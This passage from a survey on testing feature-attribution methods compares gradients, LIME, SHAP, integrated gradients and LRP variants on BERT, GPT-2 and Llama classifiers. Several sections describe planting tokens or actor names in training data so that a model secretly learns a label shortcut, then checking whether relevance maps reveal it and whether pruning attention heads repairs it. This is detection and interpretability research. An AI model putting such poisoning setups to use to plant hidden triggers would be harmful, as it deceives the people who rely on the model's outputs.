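- Ordered pair: both tokens occur, and whichever comes first determines the class.

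These copies made the training data 20% larger. For the two-token rules, Bastings and colleagues also put one of the special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so the model couldn't rely on one token alone.

To check that the models had learned the rules, they were tested on texts whose labels depended only on the special tokens. Both kinds of model got at least 99.7% of these right. Models trained on the original data got 50%, so the other words did not help. This is much better evidence of what a model depends on than a person's guess about which words matter in a film review.

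The next table shows the share of the special tokens that each method ranked first, for the single-token rule, or in the top two, for the other rules. Each figure is an average over SST2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | BiLSTM, single | BiLSTM, context | BiLSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
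| Gradient, mean of entries | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Input times gradient | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The length of the gradient is almost perfect for BERT, but for the BiLSTM it usually finds only one of two tokens. On the toxicity comments with the context rule, a reader would have to check the top 26 tokens in the BiLSTM's maps, on average, to see both. LIME and integrated gradients also do worse with two tokens than with one, so success with a single planted word doesn't show that a method can find a phrase.

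Small choices, such as how to reduce a token's gradient vector to a single number, matter as much as the method. With BERT, the same gradients score 0.99 when using the vector's length but 0.41 when averaging its entries, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used averages to look for single-token shortcuts in SST2 and succeeded only 12 to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the averaging.

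For BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same scores as input times gradient on all nine combinations of dataset and rule. Layer normalisation, which removes the scale of a vector, may explain this. BERT applies it right after adding the embeddings, so the gradients have the same direction all along the path to zero. For the same reason, input times gradient would be close to zero for every token, which would explain its poor results.

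Bastings and colleagues recommend the length of the gradient for checking whether a simple combination of tokens determines BERT's label. That advice fits their data, although every figure comes from a single training run and they didn't test LRP. A length has no sign, so the map can't show whether a token supports the class or counts against it.

### Weaker shortcuts

The planted tokens fully determined the label, which few real words do. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names instead. They edited film reviews so that one name occurred only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 on them. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained such names, GPT-2 correctly classified 84% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54% with the "negative" name. When 1% contained them, it misclassified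 every review with the misleading name.

They then scored the "negative" name and a random name in 1,000 positive reviews and measured how clearly each method separated the two. LIME and their own method, head-based token attribution (HTA), did better than integrated gradients. HTA selects the attention heads that most affect the choice between the two labels and computes

$$r_i = \sum_{(l,h)} a_{Ti}^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LD}\big(x_i^{l-1} W_{VO}^{l,h}\big)$$

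Here $a_{Ti}^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the last position to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ turns the token's vector into what the head would add to the last position. LD is the resulting difference between the two label scores. HTA needs one run of the model, while LIME used 3,000.

Eshuijs and colleagues designed HTA after learning how GPT-2 processes these names, so the test suits HTA. They acknowledge that if the model gathers evidence from a whole sentence at the full stop, HTA would credit the full stop, which is the same mixing problem AttCAT has.

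Relevance should also fall as a shortcut becomes less reliable. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) checked this on 100 Yelp reviews and found that the SHAP values of the planted words shrank as the words became weaker predictors of the label. This test is a useful minimum requirement, but a method could pass it and still rank the words wrongly in individual reviews.

### Subject and verb

Grammar can provide a known answer that doesn't have to be planted in the data. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys", not "cabinet". *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, by Arras and colleagues, uses 29,000 such examples from natural text to compare LRP with other methods. An automatic parser identified the subject in each example. Each map explains the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one, and a good map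 should rank the subject highly.

The main rival to LRP was ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the fact that the final vector at the prediction position is a sum of what each layer added to it. It splits each attention block's share of the score among the token vectors that the block drew on, treating attention weights as constants. To trace these vectors back to the input tokens, it multiplies matrices of contributions across layers, much as rollout multiplies attention weights. The shares of the feed-forward layers stay where they are:

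$$\sum_t R_t + \sum_l \tilde{R}^l = s$$

Here $R_t$ is the relevance of token $t$, $\tilde{R}^l$ is the contribution of the feed-forward layer $l$ at the prediction position, and $s$ is the score. If the score is 5 and the feed-forward layers contribute 2, the token relevances sum to only 3. LRP would also trace the other 2 back to the tokens.

The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-ranked tokens belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit has no values for BERT because it would need a substantial redesign for that architecture.

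| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Input times gradient | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
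| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP is clearly best for Llama, while ALTI-Logit is best for GPT-2, with CP-LRP second on both the larger and smaller GPT-2 models. Arras and colleagues conclude that explanation quality differs between model families, but they don't know why. The plain gradient ties for first on the smaller BERT, which is consistent with the shortcut tests. On Llama it is barely better than random, so the advice to use gradient lengths for BERT doesn't carry over.

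Even the best maps put much of their relevance on words other than the subject. For Llama 3.2 1B, only 39% of AttnLRP's positive relevance fell on the subject. This may not be an error, because other words can also show whether the verb should be singular or plural. In "These keys are", the word "these" is already plural, and BERT's input also includes the words after the verb. Arras and colleagues used only sentences where the model chose the right verb form, but that doesn't prove the model relied on the subject.

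An error in the known answer can also distort a comparison. Ferrando and colleagues had used a similar benchmark but took the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. They reported a score of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, using a measure that is 1 when a subject token ranks first and 0.5 when it ranks second. With the correct subjects, Arras and colleagues got 0.81.

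For classifiers, the results show only how well a method finds a decisive word in a particular kind of model. A Llama model that chooses between "positive" and "negative" after a prompt computes its answer in much the same way as one that chooses between "is" and "are". But most sentences have one subject, while a review can contain a dozen words of praise and several complaints. The grammar test doesn't show how well a method divides relevance among them, and it doesn't cover a fine-tuned classification head. The results are a good reason to try AttnLRP first on a Llama classifier, but that classifier should then have its own test.

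### Answers that come from the data

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Dox and colleagues (2026) use a known-answer test that is closer to text classification. They took 1,610 sentences from plot summaries of well-known books and wrote male, female and non-binary versions of each. BERT had to tell the versions apart, and a correct relevance map would highlight the gendered words. In one dataset they changed every gendered word, and in the other only those that referred to the grammatical subject.

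Among the established methods, integrated gradients, LIME and Gradient SHAP (a sampling method related to Shapley values) did best on BERT, but none did as well as a baseline that doesn't use the model. The baseline scores each word by how strongly it is associated with the label in the data, so a word gets the same score in every sentence and for every classifier.

A map that uses no information about the model can't be the most faithful one except by luck, so the benchmark's score must instead reward highlighting words that are statistically linked to the label. Wilming and colleagues intend this and call it data-centric correctness. It differs from faithfulness if BERT uses "kitchen" as a sign of a female sentence, as it may have learned to do before fine-tuning. A faithful map would then highlight "kitchen" and score lower.

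Still, the data constrain the model more than this objection implies. A classifier that ignored the changed words would give all three versions of a sentence the same label and be right only a third of the time. The fine-tuned BERT models were right in at least 98.7% of cases when all gendered words had changed, so the changed words must decide nearly every label. These words can include the verb, since "She touches" becomes "They touch".

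Words unrelated to the label can also affect a classifier's score. Suppose a shop's website adds "Great offers in our store!" to some reviews, equally often to good and bad ones. "Store" is then unrelated to the writer's opinion, but a classifier can use it to discount the word "great". Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, LRP, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients among the methods that assign importance to suppressors, and treats this as a failure. Assigning importance to "store" is correct for showing what the classifier depends on, because removing the word would change the score, but misleading for showing which words express an opinion.

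### Evidence that people marked

In ERASER and in the film reviews that Chefer and colleagues used, people marked the passages that support a label, and their marks serve as the known answer. Researchers then measure how much a map's top tokens overlap with the marks. If people marked "very slow" and the map's top two tokens are "slow" and "is", one of the two tokens matches.

A list of sentiment words would do well on this test without access to the classifier, just as the model-free baseline did on the gendered sentences. Agreement with the marks therefore measures plausibility. It suggests faithfulness only if we already have reason to believe that the classifier uses the same evidence people do.

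The GPT-2 model with the planted names doesn't classify text the way a person would, and neither did the invented classifier that relied on "runtime". Eshuijs and colleagues give the example of a review whose writer starts a Morgan Freeman film excitedly but dozes off. A person would mark "dozed off", but if the actor's name determines the label, a faithful map should highlight the name.

Using only correctly classified reviews doesn't solve this. When Eshuijs and colleagues inserted the "positive" name into positive reviews, accuracy rose from 84% to 97%, so the name corrected the label in about one review in eight. A faithful map of those reviews should highlight the name, although people would mark the praise. The problem also occurs without planted words. Bastings and colleagues cite studies in which BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the prose when a review contains a rating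 such as "7 / 10".

### What complete methods cannot reveal

All these tests compare maps with a known answer for particular models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a map can reveal about a model when nothing else is known about it. They want to know how the output changes when one input varies within some range around its present value. For example, a map might be used to judge whether raising an applicant's income would make a loan more likely, or whether the output doesn't depend on income at all.

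The argument has these premises:

1. The attribution method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline.
2. The method is linear. If a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.
3. The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the question is about.
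4. The possible models include some with any given behaviour inside the range and a simple continuation, made of straight pieces, outside it.

From these premises, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any behaviour inside the range can occur with any attribution. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the actual input and still have the same map.

An attribution that satisfies completeness doesn't necessarily show how a model responds to small changes in its input. Suppose two models each take a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. As the input goes from 0 to 1, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, and it keeps rising after that. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.5 halfway, falls back to 1 and keeps falling. Completeness gives the input an attribution of 1 in both cases, because both outputs have risen by 1 overall. But a small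 increase from the actual input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Conversely, changing a model's output only at the baseline changes the attribution, although the model behaves the same near the actual input.

If someone uses the map to decide between two such behaviours, the theorem limits the result to

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of recognising one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of recognising the other, each taken for the model where that chance is lowest. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both. A rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 can have a specificity of at most 0.1.

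SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions on the method, so the theorem covers them. It doesn't cover gradients, LIME or leave-one-out, because they aren't complete. It also doesn't directly cover AttnLRP, because AttnLRP's scores don't add up to a difference from a baseline, but this isn't evidence in AttnLRP's favour.

To address the most likely objection, that trained networks aren't worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The experiments included no text, and they asked about small changes to one input, which suits gradients.

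The theorem fits text imperfectly because a word is either present or absent. If the question is about removing a word and the baseline is the text without it, the baseline is no longer outside the range of changes. But the two classifiers that both gave "good" a Shapley value of −0.25 in "not good" still show the same kind of failure. Deleting the word changes the score by 2.5 in one and by 0.25 in the other, and a reader can't tell from the map which is which.

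The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose attributions do determine their behaviour, or to sufficiently small changes, for which the gradient gives the right answer by definition. It also doesn't prevent anyone from changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on ten pixels of a watermark more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The question is usually simpler for a word in a review. One extra run with "slow" masked shows directly how masking it changes the output.

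*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and shows that scores for groups can succeed where scores for single inputs fail. Similarly, in the "not good" example, a separate score for the pair would distinguish the two classifiers.

### When methods disagree

The theorem limits what a map can reveal, whether or not another map agrees with it. Sarpong and Commey also see it as a reason why disagreement between methods isn't accidental, but it doesn't show this, because it would hold even if all complete and linear methods produced identical maps.

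Before interpreting a disagreement between two relevance maps, one should check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units. One map may explain a probability while the other explains a class score, or one may score words while the other scores pieces of words. According to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), the choice of baseline can also lead people to misinterpret a map.

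How much explanation methods appear to disagree also depends on how disagreement is measured. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) cites a study of software defects in which methods disagreed most about which features ranked highest, less about the full ranking, and least about the signs. This is a problem for highlighted text, because readers mostly look at the highest-ranked words.

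Two methods that share a weakness can make the same mistakes, so agreement among several maps is no substitute for a test with a known answer. In the BERT shortcut tests, for example, input times gradient and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had identical, poor scores.

### Finding a model's faults

Developers often want to use maps to find faults they don't yet know about. The shortcut tests measure whether a map ranks the right tokens first, but not whether a person would notice the shortcut from it. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlights. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues warned that explanations computed after training may be ineffective for detecting an unknown spurious correlation.

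Rare shortcuts are harder to find by reading individual maps. If a misleading name occurs in 0.3% of reviews, a developer who reads the maps of 100 randomly chosen reviews has only a 26% chance of seeing it. It would be better to average each word's relevance over the whole dataset first and read individual maps afterwards. But someone would still have to recognise that a highly ranked name is a fault and not a sign that the actor makes good films.

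Attribution is more promising once developers suspect a fault. Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the attention heads that responded to the planted names. This cut the average loss of accuracy from misleading names from 30 percentage points to 6, while accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than one point. The result is evidence that attribution can help repair a known fault, but the researchers already knew which names to look for, so it doesn't show that attribution helps people discover one.
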